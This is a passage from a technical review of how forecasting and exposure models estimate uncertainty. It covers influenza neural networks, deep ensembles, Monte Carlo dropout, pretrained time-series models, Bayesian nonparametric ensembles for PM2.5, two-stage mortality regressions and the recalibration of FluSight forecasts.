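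The team also compared their best networks with Dante, a leading statistical model that learns from illness rates in individual states and regions. To match Dante's set-up, they trained the networks on all other seasons, including later ones, and withheld the two extra weeks of search data. On average the networks had 12% higher skill and 5% lower error than Dante, although the two performed about equally at 28 days. With the extra search data, the networks had 34% higher skill and 14% lower error.

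Dante's intervals were better calibrated, and sometimes more than twice as wide. Morris and colleagues argue that calibration matters less when a model's forecasts are worse overall. Wide intervals can achieve high coverage simply because of their width. In *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026), one model's extremely wide 95% intervals contained every outcome in a Belgian dataset. Still, a planner who relies on the upper limit needs outcomes to stay below it about as often as the model's stated probability implies, and higher average skill doesn't ensure that.

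In their 28-day forecasts, the networks also put the four seasonal peaks three to six weeks too early. Dante put one peak ten weeks early and the other three one or two weeks late. The team counts the networks' early peaks as useful warnings, but a hospital that relied on them might bring in extra staff six weeks too soon.

Another structural weakness of the iterative network is that its input doesn't include how far ahead it is forecasting. Morris (2024), in *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, argues that model uncertainty should grow with the horizon, and found that it didn't grow as expected in this network. The Bayesian layer runs once for each forecast day. If each run draws fresh weights, an upward error on one day can cancel a downward error on the next. Over 28 days, independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 5,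 while the same error repeated every day adds up to 28. In a revised version, Morris changed the sampling procedure to improve the uncertainty estimates.

### Deep ensembles

Even with a Bayesian layer, results varied from one training run to the next, so Morris and colleagues trained each network from ten random starting points. They averaged the ten forecasts and the ten variances. Like Flusion's averaging of quantiles, this leaves out the disagreement between the networks. They considered other ways of combining the networks, including one that keeps the disagreement, but found the simple average gave the best forecasts.

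To build a deep ensemble, the forecaster trains several networks independently, often five, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. The total variance is calculated the same way as for draws from a Bayesian layer, but the networks differ more than the draws do. Training from separate starting points tends to end in quite different solutions, whereas a variational layer samples near a single solution. One network might extend a January decline while another, with an equally good forecasting record, predicts a second peak.

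According to Gillis and Trappenberg, deep ensembles have consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration in independent benchmarks, though the gap narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Five networks take five times the computing and storage of one, which is manageable for a small influenza model but may not be for a very large network. Their survey centres on classification, where training sets are usually much larger than an epidemic record, so the ranking may not hold for influenza.

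### Monte Carlo dropout in Japanese prefectures

Monte Carlo dropout produces a spread of forecasts from a single trained network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. Normally all units are on when the network makes a forecast, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units and runs the network many times on the same input. The mean of the runs is the forecast, and their variance estimates model uncertainty.

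Forecasting with dropout is mathematically a crude form of variational inference, in which a unit's weights either keep their trained values or drop to zero. It requires extra runs but no extra training. However, the spread of the forecasts depends on the dropout rate, which the forecaster chooses. Suppose two units contribute 60 and 40 to a forecast of 100, and the network scales up the remaining units to keep the average at 100. The standard deviation across runs is 72 with a dropout rate of 50%, but 24 with a rate of 10%. Retraining at a new rate would also change the weights, but the rate would still affect the spread.

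Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2021) used this technique in *Predicting regional influenza epidemics with uncertainty estimation using commuting data in Japan* to forecast the weekly number of influenza patients in 47 prefectures. Their network linked prefectures by the number of commuters between them, so a rise in Osaka could affect the forecast for Nara. For each of four test seasons, they trained the network on three years of data, measured its errors on a fourth year, and tested it on a fifth.

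They started from a method that Zhu and Laptev had devised for forecasting at Uber. It takes the standard deviation across the dropout runs as model uncertainty and the typical (root mean square) error in the fourth year as noise, then adds the two as variances:

total = √(model² + noise²)

If the dropout runs have a standard deviation of 30 patients and the past error is 40, the total standard deviation is √(900 + 1,600) = 50. A 95% interval extends 1.96 × 50 = 98 patients on each side of the forecast. Most of that width comes from the past error, since the interval would be only a fifth narrower without any dropout spread.

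The original method uses one noise estimate for the whole year, so winter errors make the summer intervals far too wide. Murayama and colleagues instead estimated the noise from five weeks around the same point in the previous year. For two-week-ahead forecasts, this cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 1,473 patients to 1,017, while coverage fell only from 90.1% to 89.1%. When they used a single week, coverage dropped to 86.0%, which is unsurprising because the estimate then rests on one past error.

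Coverage was between 85% and 91% in all versions, below the intended 95%. In principle the formula should give coverage above 95%, because errors on a separate year already include the model's mistakes and adding the dropout spread counts some of them again. The more likely cause of the shortfall is that epidemics differed from year to year, so errors from a milder winter were a poor guide to errors in a severe one. Every model in the study forecast too low a peak in 2018, when the epidemic was much larger than in previous years, and too high a peak in 2020.

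### Trees against networks on six diseases

Keshavamurthy and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of coverage, with about 15,600 forecasts per model. Their error figures include only places where the disease was present.

| Model | Source of the interval | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean absolute error (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Bootstrapping | 94.4% | 20.8 |
| ARIMA | Statistical model | 93.6% | 115.2 |
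| SARIMAX (seasonal ARIMA with extra inputs) | Statistical model | 89.6% | 113.1 |
| Random forest | Bootstrapping | 88.3% | 19.0 |
| XGBoost | Bootstrapping | 86.6% | 20.5 |
| Prophet | Statistical model | 84.0% | 20.6 |
| LSTM network | Quantile regression | 8.2% | 21.4 |
| Transformer network | Quantile regression | 8.1% | 24.2 |
| Recurrent network | Quantile regression | 8.0% | 22.1 |

The three networks' point forecasts were only slightly worse than the trees', but their intervals missed more than nine outcomes in ten. Zero counts can't fully explain this. Many places had no cases in most months, and an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 cases misses a count of zero harmlessly. But coverage was just as poor when the team looked at each disease and country separately, including campylobacteriosis, which has large counts in most countries.

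The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type, because the trees' intervals came from actual past errors, while the networks had to learn the outer quantiles from at most 48 monthly counts per region. It is good evidence against trusting a network's quantiles when the record is short, but weaker evidence that trees are better calibrated in general. The study did not test Bayesian layers, dropout or ensembles.

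### Why short epidemic records lead to narrow intervals

Like the version of Flusion trained only on admissions, the Japanese network had many rows but few epidemics, with 7,332 training cases from 47 prefectures over three winters. Morris and colleagues used a smooth curve to turn each weekly rate into seven daily rates, which added no information. A Bayesian method that treated those days as independent would underestimate standard errors by a factor of about √7, or 2.6. The team could offset this through the weight on the prior penalty, which they tuned on past seasons.

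Overfitting narrows the intervals further, because a network that makes unusually small errors in training learns too small a σ from them. Measuring errors on a separate year, as in Japan, avoids this problem but leaves only one winter to represent all future ones. An ensemble does not help either if all its members were trained on the same few winters.

Tests on past data can make a model's intervals look more reliable than they are in live forecasting. Influpaint, the FluSight model that treats a season as an image and fills in the missing weeks, had only 20 surveillance samples to learn from, so its developers added 1,240 simulated epidemics. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that training on the best mix gave a WIS about 8% lower than training on surveillance data alone and 11% lower than training on simulations alone. In a retrospective test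 on the 2024–25 season, the model's 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes, compared with 52.6% in its live forecasts that season. Its 50% intervals contained 51% in the test and 14.8% live. The retrospective test used corrected counts that weren't available at the time, and Influpaint does not adjust for reporting delays. The algorithm may also have changed between the two, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap.

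### Pretrained and language-model forecasters

When the record is short, forecasters can also use a pretrained time-series model. Its developers train a network on a large collection of series from other fields, such as traffic, sales and electricity use, and forecasters apply it to a new series with little or no further training. Among these models, Chronos converts numbers into tokens, much as a language model does with words, and Time-LLM passes stretches of data through an existing language model.

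In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared 17 deep-learning models that forecast influenza in ten US regions one to four weeks ahead. On about 20 years of outpatient data, their own MultiFoundationCore, which combines several pretrained forecasters, had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.382. PatchTST, a network that works directly on numbers, had an error of 0.439 without pretraining and 0.412 after pretraining on influenza hospitalizations. The best Chronos model had an error of 0.683, and Time-LLM had 0.724. All of these errors were lower than ARIMA's 0.962.

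The ranking changed on hospitalizations, where the data covered only about three years. Among models that used hospital data alone, a recurrent network with a few units had the lowest error, 0.0026 on a normalized scale, against 0.0036 for PatchTST and 0.0060 for Time-LLM. Adding outpatient data improved almost every model, and MultiFoundationCore then had slightly lower error than the small recurrent network. These results fit the view that large networks overfit short records, but Jafari and colleagues evaluated only point forecasts, so their study can't show what happens to the networks' prediction intervals. They describe MultiFoundationCore's forecasts as staying calibrated at longer horizons, but their evidence is squared error, which doesn't measure calibration, and they leave the testing of uncertainty and calibration to future work.

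*EpiCastBench* (2026) found a similar dependence on the amount of data. Pretrained models, including the newer Chronos-2, did well on moderate and large epidemic datasets, but their advantage was less consistent on small datasets with many zeros.

*Chronos-2* (2026) comes closer to testing intervals. Its developers used the model, without training it on the task, to forecast respiratory infections and influenza-like illness in 31 European countries over 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026. They compared its forecasts with those of the ensemble from RespiCast, the European forecast hub, using the WIS relative to a simple baseline. Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, especially when it forecast all countries together.

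A good WIS doesn't guarantee good coverage, as Influpaint's live results showed. Chronos-2's developers measured coverage on three general collections of series, and Chronos-2 had the best calibration in nearly every comparison. They report only the WIS for the European epidemics, so the coverage of its intervals there is unknown.

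## A Bayesian ensemble that separates sources of uncertainty: fine-particle air pollution

Researchers who study air pollution and health need to know how much pollution each person in a study breathed. They cannot fit millions of people with monitors, so they use black-box predictions as data. They are most concerned about PM2.5, particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Spatially Adaptive Ensemble Learning with Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, cite an estimate that it caused 4.2 million deaths in 2015. An error in an influenza forecast becomes apparent within weeks, but nobody measures the true PM2.5 concentration at most home addresses, so a wrong prediction there may never be noticed.

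### Exposure where no monitor stands

Fine-particle monitors are sparse and mostly urban, and most of those run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) take a reading only every third or sixth day, according to *A Bayesian Downscaler Model to Estimate Daily PM2.5 Levels*. Researchers fill the gaps with models. One widely used national model combines a neural network, gradient boosting and a random forest (an average of many separately grown decision trees), using more than 100 variables such as satellite images, weather and land use. Its daily estimates for 2000–2016, on a 1 km grid, are public in NASA SEDAC's *Daily and Annual PM2.5 Concentrations for the Contiguous United States, 1-km Grids* (2024).

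*Air quality and cancer risk in the All of Us Research Program*, one of the health studies that rely on this model, gives a cross-validated R² of 0.86 for the model's daily values at 2,156 EPA sites, meaning that the predictions explain 86% of the variance in the readings. This figure is an average over places with monitors, so it doesn't give the likely error at a rural address 60 km from the nearest monitor.

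Other groups have built their own models, which give different estimates. Li and colleagues describe a study of coronary artery disease in which the effect of PM2.5 differed between urban and rural residents under some exposure models but not under others. They also note an EPA advisory committee's 2019 objection that health studies treat estimated pollution levels as known.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Estimating Daily Concentrations*, used a Bayesian version of boosted trees, which estimates its own uncertainty, to predict four components of PM2.5 in California. But the interval from a single model doesn't account for the possibility that a different model is right.

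### Three additions to a weighted average

The Bayesian nonparametric ensemble (BNE) starts from several finished models and needs only their predictions. Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, define it in two steps. The first gives a central prediction for a place x:

μ(x) = ω₁f₁(x) + … + ω_K f_K(x) + δ(x)

Each f is one model's prediction, each ω is its weight, and δ corrects errors that the models share. The second step gives the probability that the concentration Y is at or below some value y:

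P(Y ≤ y) = G[Φ(y)]

Here Φ is the cumulative probability under a bell curve centred on μ(x), and the function G reshapes the curve. The weights, δ and G all have posterior distributions. "Nonparametric" means that δ and G can take almost any smooth shape that the data support, instead of following a formula with a few parameters.

The correction δ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole surfaces instead of single numbers. Imagine a map of the ensemble's error at every point in a region. Before seeing any readings, the modeller assumes that the error at each point follows a bell curve around zero, and that errors at nearby points are similar. A function called the kernel sets how fast this similarity fades with distance. BNE uses the Matérn 3/2 kernel, in which the correlation between two points d kilometres apart is

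(1 + √3 d/l) × e^(−√3 d/l)

where l is the length-scale, which the model estimates from the data.

A monitor shows the ensemble's error at one point, and the kernel determines how strongly errors at nearby locations are correlated with it. Suppose the ensemble is 1 µg/m³ too high at a precise monitor, the length-scale is 20 km, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 µg/m³ before the reading. The best correction at another location is the error at the monitor times the correlation between the two locations, and the remaining variance is one minus the squared correlation.

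| Distance from the monitor | Correlation | Correction (µg/m³) | Remaining standard deviation (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 km | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.62 |
| 20 km | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.88 |
| 40 km | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.99 |

At 40 km, the monitor barely changes the ensemble's prediction, and the uncertainty is almost as large as it would be without it. Flusion's trees, by contrast, give a case far outside the training data the same spread as the nearest group of training cases.

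The function G accounts for errors that don't follow a bell curve. Pollution readings, for example, often have a long upper tail. A bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 has 97.5% of its probability below 11.9 and 99% below 12.7. Suppose that at similar places, only 95% of readings are below the first value and 97.5% are below the second. G then maps 0.975 to 0.95 and 0.99 to 0.975, which moves the upper end of the 95% interval from 11.9 to 12.7. G is also a Gaussian process, constrained so that probabilities rise from 0 to 1. Far from any data, it leaves the bell curve unchanged.

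### Measuring each part

Liu and colleagues divide the uncertainty at each place into an aleatoric part and two epistemic parts. Parametric uncertainty concerns the weights, assuming that a weighted average is the right kind of model. Structural uncertainty concerns whether it is the right kind of model, and is represented by δ and G.

They measure the parts with entropy, a number that grows as a distribution spreads out. For a bell curve with variance v, it is ½ ln(2πe v). The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if the true weights, δ and G were known. The epistemic part is the mutual information between these unknowns and the outcome, which is the average amount by which knowing them would reduce the entropy. To divide the epistemic part, they fit the model with the weights alone, then with δ added, then with G added as well. The mutual information in the first fit is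 the parametric part, and the increases in the second and third fits are the structural part.

Suppose two models predict 8 and 12 µg/m³ at one address. Their weights sum to 1, and each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.25, so the weighted average has a standard deviation of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Suppose also that the noise has a variance of 1, δ adds a variance of 2, and G changes nothing.

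| Part | Variance | Entropy or mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 1 | 1.42 |
| Parametric | 1 | ½ ln(2/1) = 0.35 |
| Structural | 2 | ½ ln(4/2) = 0.35 |
| Total | 4 | 2.11 |

The 95% interval extends 3.9 µg/m³ on each side of the prediction, compared with 2.0 for the noise alone. If both models had predicted 10, uncertainty about the weights would not affect the prediction, so the parametric part would be zero.

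The last column is easy to misread because noise makes up two-thirds of its total but only a quarter of the variance. Entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from micrograms to nanograms would raise the aleatoric figure by ln(1,000), or 6.9, and leave the other two parts unchanged. Percentage shares of entropy therefore have little meaning, though maps can still show where each part is relatively large. Li and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, use variances and the law of total variance instead.

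### Eastern Massachusetts in 2011

Liu and colleagues applied BNE to annual PM2.5 in eastern Massachusetts in 2011, with three published models and readings from 43 monitors. The two epistemic parts made up most of the uncertainty, which the team attributes to the small number of monitors. More monitors or better models could therefore narrow the intervals.

Parametric uncertainty was especially large northwest of Boston, where the three models disagree and there is little evidence to choose between them. Liu and colleagues suggest examining each model's performance there more closely. A few temporary monitors would also help, since readings are most useful for choosing between models where their predictions differ most.

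To find bias shared by all three models, the team computed the posterior probability that δ is above zero. A value near 1 means the ensemble is probably too low, a value near 0 means it is probably too high, and a value near 0.5 means there is no evidence of bias. They found signs of overestimation on the coast slightly north of Boston and around a monitor in Worcester, to the west. Switching between the three models would not reliably help there, because δ captures error that no weighting of them can explain. The modellers would need new inputs, perhaps better data on sea air or local emissions. The agency should first check the Worcester monitor, since a single instrument that reads low or stands in an unusually clean spot would produce the same pattern.

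### Whether the parts can be separated

Li and colleagues warn that the data alone cannot separate the weights from δ. If all three models predict too low in one area, larger weights or a positive δ can fit the readings equally well. A flexible δ can also absorb so much of the pattern that the weights are estimated wrongly. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the weights first, then δ, then G. This gives a stable answer, but one that depends partly on the order of fitting.

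The order also matters for the entropy calculation. In the example above, adding the weights first gave 0.35 for each epistemic part. Adding δ first would give ½ ln 3 = 0.55 for the structural part and ½ ln(4/3) = 0.14 for the parametric part. The total is the same, but an agency that used the split to choose between funding monitors and funding better models could reach a different decision.

The border between noise and structural uncertainty depends on the kernel. Each monitor in Massachusetts supplied one annual average, so there were no repeated readings at the same place to estimate the noise from. Suppose a monitor beside a highway reads 2 µg/m³ above its neighbours. With a short length-scale, the model treats the difference as a local feature of the pollution map, which more monitors could trace, but with a long one it treats it as noise, which no monitor can reduce. Only pairs of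 monitors that stand close together can show which is right, and a network of 43 has few of them. The modeller's prior for the length-scale therefore strongly influences where the border falls. If the length-scale in the earlier table were 10 km instead of 20, the remaining standard deviation 10 km from the monitor would be 0.88 instead of 0.62.

Another weakness of the Gaussian process is that, once the length-scale and noise are fixed, its variance depends on the monitors' locations, not their readings. The interval near a monitor is therefore the same whether the ensemble was wrong there by 5 µg/m³ or exactly right. A large error widens the intervals only if it changes the estimated length-scale or noise, and then it widens them across the whole region.

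These objections apply more to the labels than to the total uncertainty. They also fit the view of Gillis and Trappenberg that the border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention. An agency could refit the ensemble with other kernels and base models, and act on the features that persist. One feature persisted when Li and colleagues used a different set of three models and 51 monitors across eastern New England. They again found high uncertainty in the north and northwest, where the two models with the largest weights tend to disagree.

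### How much the ensemble improves accuracy

In *Adaptive and Calibrated Ensemble Learning with Dependent Tail-free Process*, Liu, Paisley and colleagues (2018) tested an early version of the method that let the weights vary from place to place, so that one model could have the most weight in the city and another in the countryside. This version included a Gaussian-process correction but not the function G. They left out each of the 43 monitors in turn and predicted its reading from the others. The typical (root mean square) error was 0.76 µg/m³, compared with 1.54 for ordinary stacking, which gives each model one fixed weight, and 1.68 for a plain average.

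That gap nearly disappeared in the later test by Li and colleagues, who used the full model with location-dependent weights. BNE had an error of 0.840 and stacking 0.862, a difference far smaller than the standard deviations across test groups, which were about 0.3. The gap narrowed mostly because stacking improved, by much more than BNE got worse. The two tests used different base models and different forms of stacking.

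The test was also harder because Li and colleagues left out whole clusters of neighbouring monitors. In the 2018 test, a left-out monitor often had a close neighbour from which the Gaussian process could fill in the value. The clustered test is a better guide to a rural address with no monitor nearby, where the correction fades towards zero.

BNE's 95% intervals contained 49 of the 51 monitor readings (96.1%), one more than stacking's (94.1%). BNE did slightly better than stacking when the team started its correction from the stacking prediction, but slightly worse, with an error of 0.872, when they started it from zero.

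The function G made almost no difference in New England. Without it, the error was 0.841 and the average negative log-likelihood (the loss Morris and colleagues used to train their networks) was 0.967 instead of 0.962. In a simulation with 1,000 skewed observations, G had cut the same loss from 0.64 to 0.22. Fifty-one annual averages are probably too few to estimate the shape of a tail. Liu and colleagues proved that BNE converges to the true distribution as the number of observations grows, which offers little assurance for a dataset this small.

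### From 43 monitors to a national grid

An exact Gaussian process calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every observation. The computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight. This is trivial for 43 monitors. But if 2,156 sites each reported every day for a year, the matrix would have about 620 billion entries and take roughly 5 terabytes just to store.

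Li and colleagues describe a shortcut called random features, which replaces the Gaussian process with a sum of waves, each with a random direction and frequency, and estimates only the height of each wave. Computation then grows in proportion to the amount of data, and they suggest that 128 waves are enough for maps that change over time. However, hundreds of thousands of readings can determine 128 heights very precisely, so the uncertainty may shrink even in areas without monitors, weakening the property that makes the method attractive. Kumar, Benavides and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Nonparametric Ensemble (BNE) for Spatio-temporal Air Pollution Predictions*, used high-performance computers to handle the computation.

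The group has used such methods to extend BNE to the whole country. An early student project, Columbia University's *Bayesian Nonparametric Ensemble Method for PM2.5 Prediction with Uncertainty*, produced nationwide predictions for several years but had not yet evaluated them on test data. Kioumourtzoglou (2024) presented national PM2.5 estimates for 2010 and plans for a global version.

Benavides, Carrillo-Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *bneR*, turned the method into a workflow for other researchers that puts the input models on a common grid, runs BNE and maps the results. They demonstrated it on nitrogen dioxide rather than fine particles, using four input models to produce daily estimates for 1 km squares in New York State in 2015. The average concentration was 6.0 parts per billion, with an average standard deviation of 1.2. The cross-validated error was 2.84, more than twice the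 stated uncertainty.

This comparison suggests that the intervals may be too narrow but does not prove it. The 1.2 is an average over the whole state, much of it rural with little nitrogen dioxide, while the 2.84 comes from places with monitors, which tend to be in cities, where levels are higher and errors larger. Checking how often the intervals contain the measured values at the monitors would answer the question. The team learned from meetings with stakeholders and other modellers that people wanted a clear explanation of how the uncertainty is estimated and what it means before they would use the product.

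### Carrying the uncertainty into a mortality estimate

A health study uses the pollution estimates in a second model, such as a regression of death rates on PM2.5, and usually treats the point prediction as the true exposure. Larin and Kowal (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology*, show what goes wrong in a simple case that they can solve exactly.

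Suppose true exposure varies between counties with a variance of 1, and monitor readings add error with a variance of 1. One more unit of exposure raises the health outcome by 4, and other causes add noise with a variance of 2. The regression result depends on which exposure figure the researcher uses.

| Exposure in the regression | Estimated effect | Apparent noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 4 | 2 |
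| Raw monitor reading | 2 | 10 |
| Best estimate from an exposure model | 4 | 10 |
| Random draws from the exposure model's posterior | 2 | 14 |

The error in raw readings spreads the counties out along the exposure axis without changing their death rates, which flattens the slope. A good exposure model pulls each reading towards the overall average, here by half, which restores the slope. But the part of the true exposure that the model didn't predict still affects the outcome, and the regression treats that effect as noise. It estimates the noise variance as 10 instead of 2, so the interval for the effect is too wide.

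Running the regression once with each random draw and pooling the results does not solve this, even though the draws include the exposure model's uncertainty. Each draw contains a new random error unrelated to the deaths, so the slope flattens again. In Larin and Kowal's simulations, the 95% intervals from this approach never contained the true effect, and neither did those from raw readings.

The correct calculation uses the health data to judge the draws as well. If a county's death rate is higher than its income and other characteristics would suggest, and PM2.5 raises mortality, then its true exposure was probably towards the upper end of the exposure model's range. Larin and Kowal's algorithm needs only the draws, not the exposure model or its data, and repeats these steps thousands of times:

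1. Start with a current value for the effect of PM2.5.
2. In each county, weight every draw by how well it fits that county's death rate, and pick one at random according to the weights.
3. Do this 500 times to get 500 candidate maps. Weight each map by how well it respects the correlation between counties, which the second step ignored, and pick one.
4. Estimate the effect again from the chosen map.

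The method has to work through single counties because weighting whole maps directly fails. In one simulation, one map out of 1,000 received more than 40% of the total weight, so the calculation hardly used the rest.

Larin and Kowal applied the method to 452 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas in 2010. They used 100 draws from the national BNE, each a map of 52,385 grid points, and averaged them by county. The BNE's estimates and uncertainty were higher in this region than in the rest of the country. The regression related the logarithm of age-adjusted mortality to PM2.5, income, education, the share of Black residents, metropolitan status and the state.

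The new method's estimate was nearly identical to the one from plugging in the BNE's average, and its interval was slightly narrower. In both, higher PM2.5 was associated with higher mortality. Only the approach that feeds in the draws without weighting them gave a very wide interval that included zero, so a researcher who chose it to be careful would have concluded that the data show no clear effect.

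The results were so close because, in the formulas, the extra noise from exposure error is proportional to the square of the effect, and the real effect was small. To see when the choice of method would matter, Larin and Kowal kept the real counties but artificially raised the effect to 0.05 and 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. The other methods then understated the effect, and their intervals missed it too often. But an effect of 0.2 would mean that 1 µg/m³ more PM2.5 raises mortality by 22%, far more than these data suggest. For effects of realistic size, a good average exposure estimate seems adequate. The choice of method matters more in studies of pollutants or outcomes with stronger effects, or with poorer exposure models.

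One weak point of the new method is that its third step needs the correlations among all 452 counties, and 100 draws are too few to estimate them. A covariance matrix computed from 100 draws has a rank of at most 99, so it lacks the inverse that the formula requires. Some additional smoothing is necessary, and the result may depend on it. Many more draws would help, and the BNE group could supply them, though they would take more storage.

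The second weak point is that errors in the health model can now distort the exposure estimates. The regression had no data on smoking. In a county where many people smoke, mortality is high for a reason the regression omits, and the algorithm will give more weight to draws with more pollution there. Statisticians sometimes block this feedback when they distrust the health model. One way is to use the draws without weighting, though this shrinks the estimated effect toward zero. Neither approach deals with confounding. If smokers live in more polluted counties, the estimated effect of PM2.5 is too high however carefully the researcher treats the exposure, and the interval around it does not account for that error.

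## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts afterwards: recalibration of influenza forecasts

The BNE estimates G, the function that reshapes its bell curve, while it fits the ensemble. Forecasters can also estimate such a function later, using only a finished model's past forecasts and the outcomes. This is called recalibration, and it suits black-box models because it does not change their inputs or parameters. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) applies it to 27 influenza forecasters. Researchers who build screening and diagnostic models apply similar methods to risk scores.

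### Where each outcome fell in its forecast

Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance that influenza-like illness will account for at most 3.0% of doctor visits next week, and the figure turns out to be exactly 3.0%. The outcome is at the forecast's 0.7 quantile, so its probability integral transform (PIT) is 0.7. The PIT is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome.

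With a calibrated forecaster, one outcome in ten falls below the 0.1 quantile, one in ten between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat. An overconfident forecaster's intervals are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. A hump in the middle means the intervals are too wide. If the forecasts are usually too low, the PIT values pile up near 1, and if they are usually too high, the values pile up near 0.

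### Reshaping the next forecast

If the forecaster keeps making the same kind of error, the histogram supplies the correction. Let g(p) be the density of the past PIT values and G(p) the share of them at or below p. The recalibrated forecast is

F*(y) = G(F(y))

and its density is

f*(y) = g(F(y)) × f(y)

The second equation multiplies the original forecast by the height of the histogram at each point.

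Suppose an overconfident forecaster's PIT values have a density of 1.5 below 0.2 and above 0.8, and 0.667 in between. Its 80% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, because 15% fall below the 0.1 quantile and 15% above the 0.9 quantile. A recalibrated 80% interval must leave 10% of outcomes on each side, so it runs from the old 0.067 quantile to the old 0.933 quantile (1.5 × 0.067 = 0.1). If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the interval widens from 2.36–3.64% to 2.25–3.75%.

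### What calibration is worth in log score

FluSight in those years used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better. Recalibration changes the density at the outcome from f(y) to g(F(y)) × f(y), so it adds log g(F(y)) to the score. To find the average gain, weight each possible PIT value p by how often it occurs, which is g(p):

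expected gain = ∫ g(p) log g(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, applied to the histogram and a flat one. It is zero when the histogram is flat and positive otherwise.

In the example, 60% of outcomes fall in the outer part of the scale and gain ln 1.5 = 0.405, while the other 40% lose the same amount. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.08 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is like giving the actual outcome about 8% more probability. In *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019) interpret the gain as what someone with the recalibrated forecast can expect to win, over time, by betting against someone using the original.

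The formula assumes that new PIT values follow the same histogram as the old ones. If the forecaster has since become calibrated, only 40% of outcomes fall in the outer part, and the same correction loses 0.08 nats.

### Twenty-seven forecasters over nine seasons

The forecasts came from the FluSight Network, a group of teams that combined their models. The teams had run every model on the nine seasons from 2010–11 to 2018–19, using the same method throughout. The models forecast seven targets for the country and each of ten regions. Four were the rate of influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, and the others were the season's onset, peak week and peak height.

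Rumack and colleagues estimated a separate G for each forecaster and target, which makes sense because calibration varies with the horizon. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the coverage of most models' 95% intervals got worse at longer horizons.

They estimated G in two ways. The nonparametric version draws a smooth curve through the cumulative shares of the past PIT values, so it can fit any shape, but it can also fit noise. The parametric version fits a beta distribution, which can be U-shaped, hump-shaped or sloped. It is more stable with little data but unreliable at the extremes, where a beta density is usually zero or infinite. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two corrected forecasts and the uncorrected one, using the weights that gave the best log score on past forecasts.

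Some errors also depend on the phase of the epidemic. Forecasters that expect too little change from week to week are too low before the peak and too high after it. Over a whole season their PIT values cluster near 0 and 1, so a single correction would widen every interval, but the forecasts need to move up in December and down in February. The team therefore corrected each forecast using only PIT values from other seasons within three weeks of the same calendar week. They used the calendar week instead of the phase because a forecaster often can't tell in real time whether the peak has passed. The calendar is an imperfect substitute, since an early wave declines in weeks when past seasons were still rising.

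For each test season, the team estimated G from the other eight. To choose the weights, they recalibrated each of those eight seasons using the remaining seven, so they never used a season's outcomes to correct its own forecasts.

### Which forecasts improved

Recalibration raised the log score of nearly every forecaster at horizons of one to four weeks. The average gain across forecasters was about as large as the gain from shortening the horizon by a week. The PIT histograms became almost flat for all but two forecasters. Those two were similar to each other and scored worse than a uniform distribution. Across forecasters, the gain in score was close to the reduction in divergence, as the formula predicts.

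Recalibration improved onset and peak forecasts for only about three-quarters of the forecasters. Once the peak has passed, a forecaster gives nearly all its probability to the correct week, which gives a PIT value of about 0.5. Many such values look like severe underconfidence, so the correction wrongly narrows forecasts made earlier in the season, when the peak was still uncertain.

Recalibration improved the official ensemble less, by about as much as shortening the forecast horizon by two days. The team got better results by recalibrating the combined forecast than by recalibrating each model before combining them, because a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is usually too wide, and only a correction at the end can remove the extra width.

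The beta version improved the average score with two training seasons, but the nonparametric version needed four. Each season supplied 77 PIT values (seven weeks in 11 places), for totals of roughly 150 and 300. As with Flusion's training data, the number of winters matters more than the number of values. Graziani and colleagues found strong correlation between successive PIT values in some series and designed their version of the method to allow for it.

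The record also has to come from the current model. Flusion, for example, gained a component in the eighth week of its first season, so its developers would have to rerun the final version on earlier winters before they could recalibrate it this way.

### A severe winter after milder ones

The hold-out scheme corrected the 2010–11 forecasts with data from later seasons, which a live forecaster would not have. Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza*, ran a stricter test on 27 models from the FluSight Network. They forecast each season from 2016–17 to 2018–19 after training only on earlier seasons.

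The methods fitted the model weights and a beta correction together. The mean log score was −3.06 for the ordinary linear pool, −3.03 with a beta correction and −3.02 with a mixture of two beta corrections. The improvement from −3.06 to −3.02 means that the forecasts gave, on average, about 4% more probability to the outcome that occurred.

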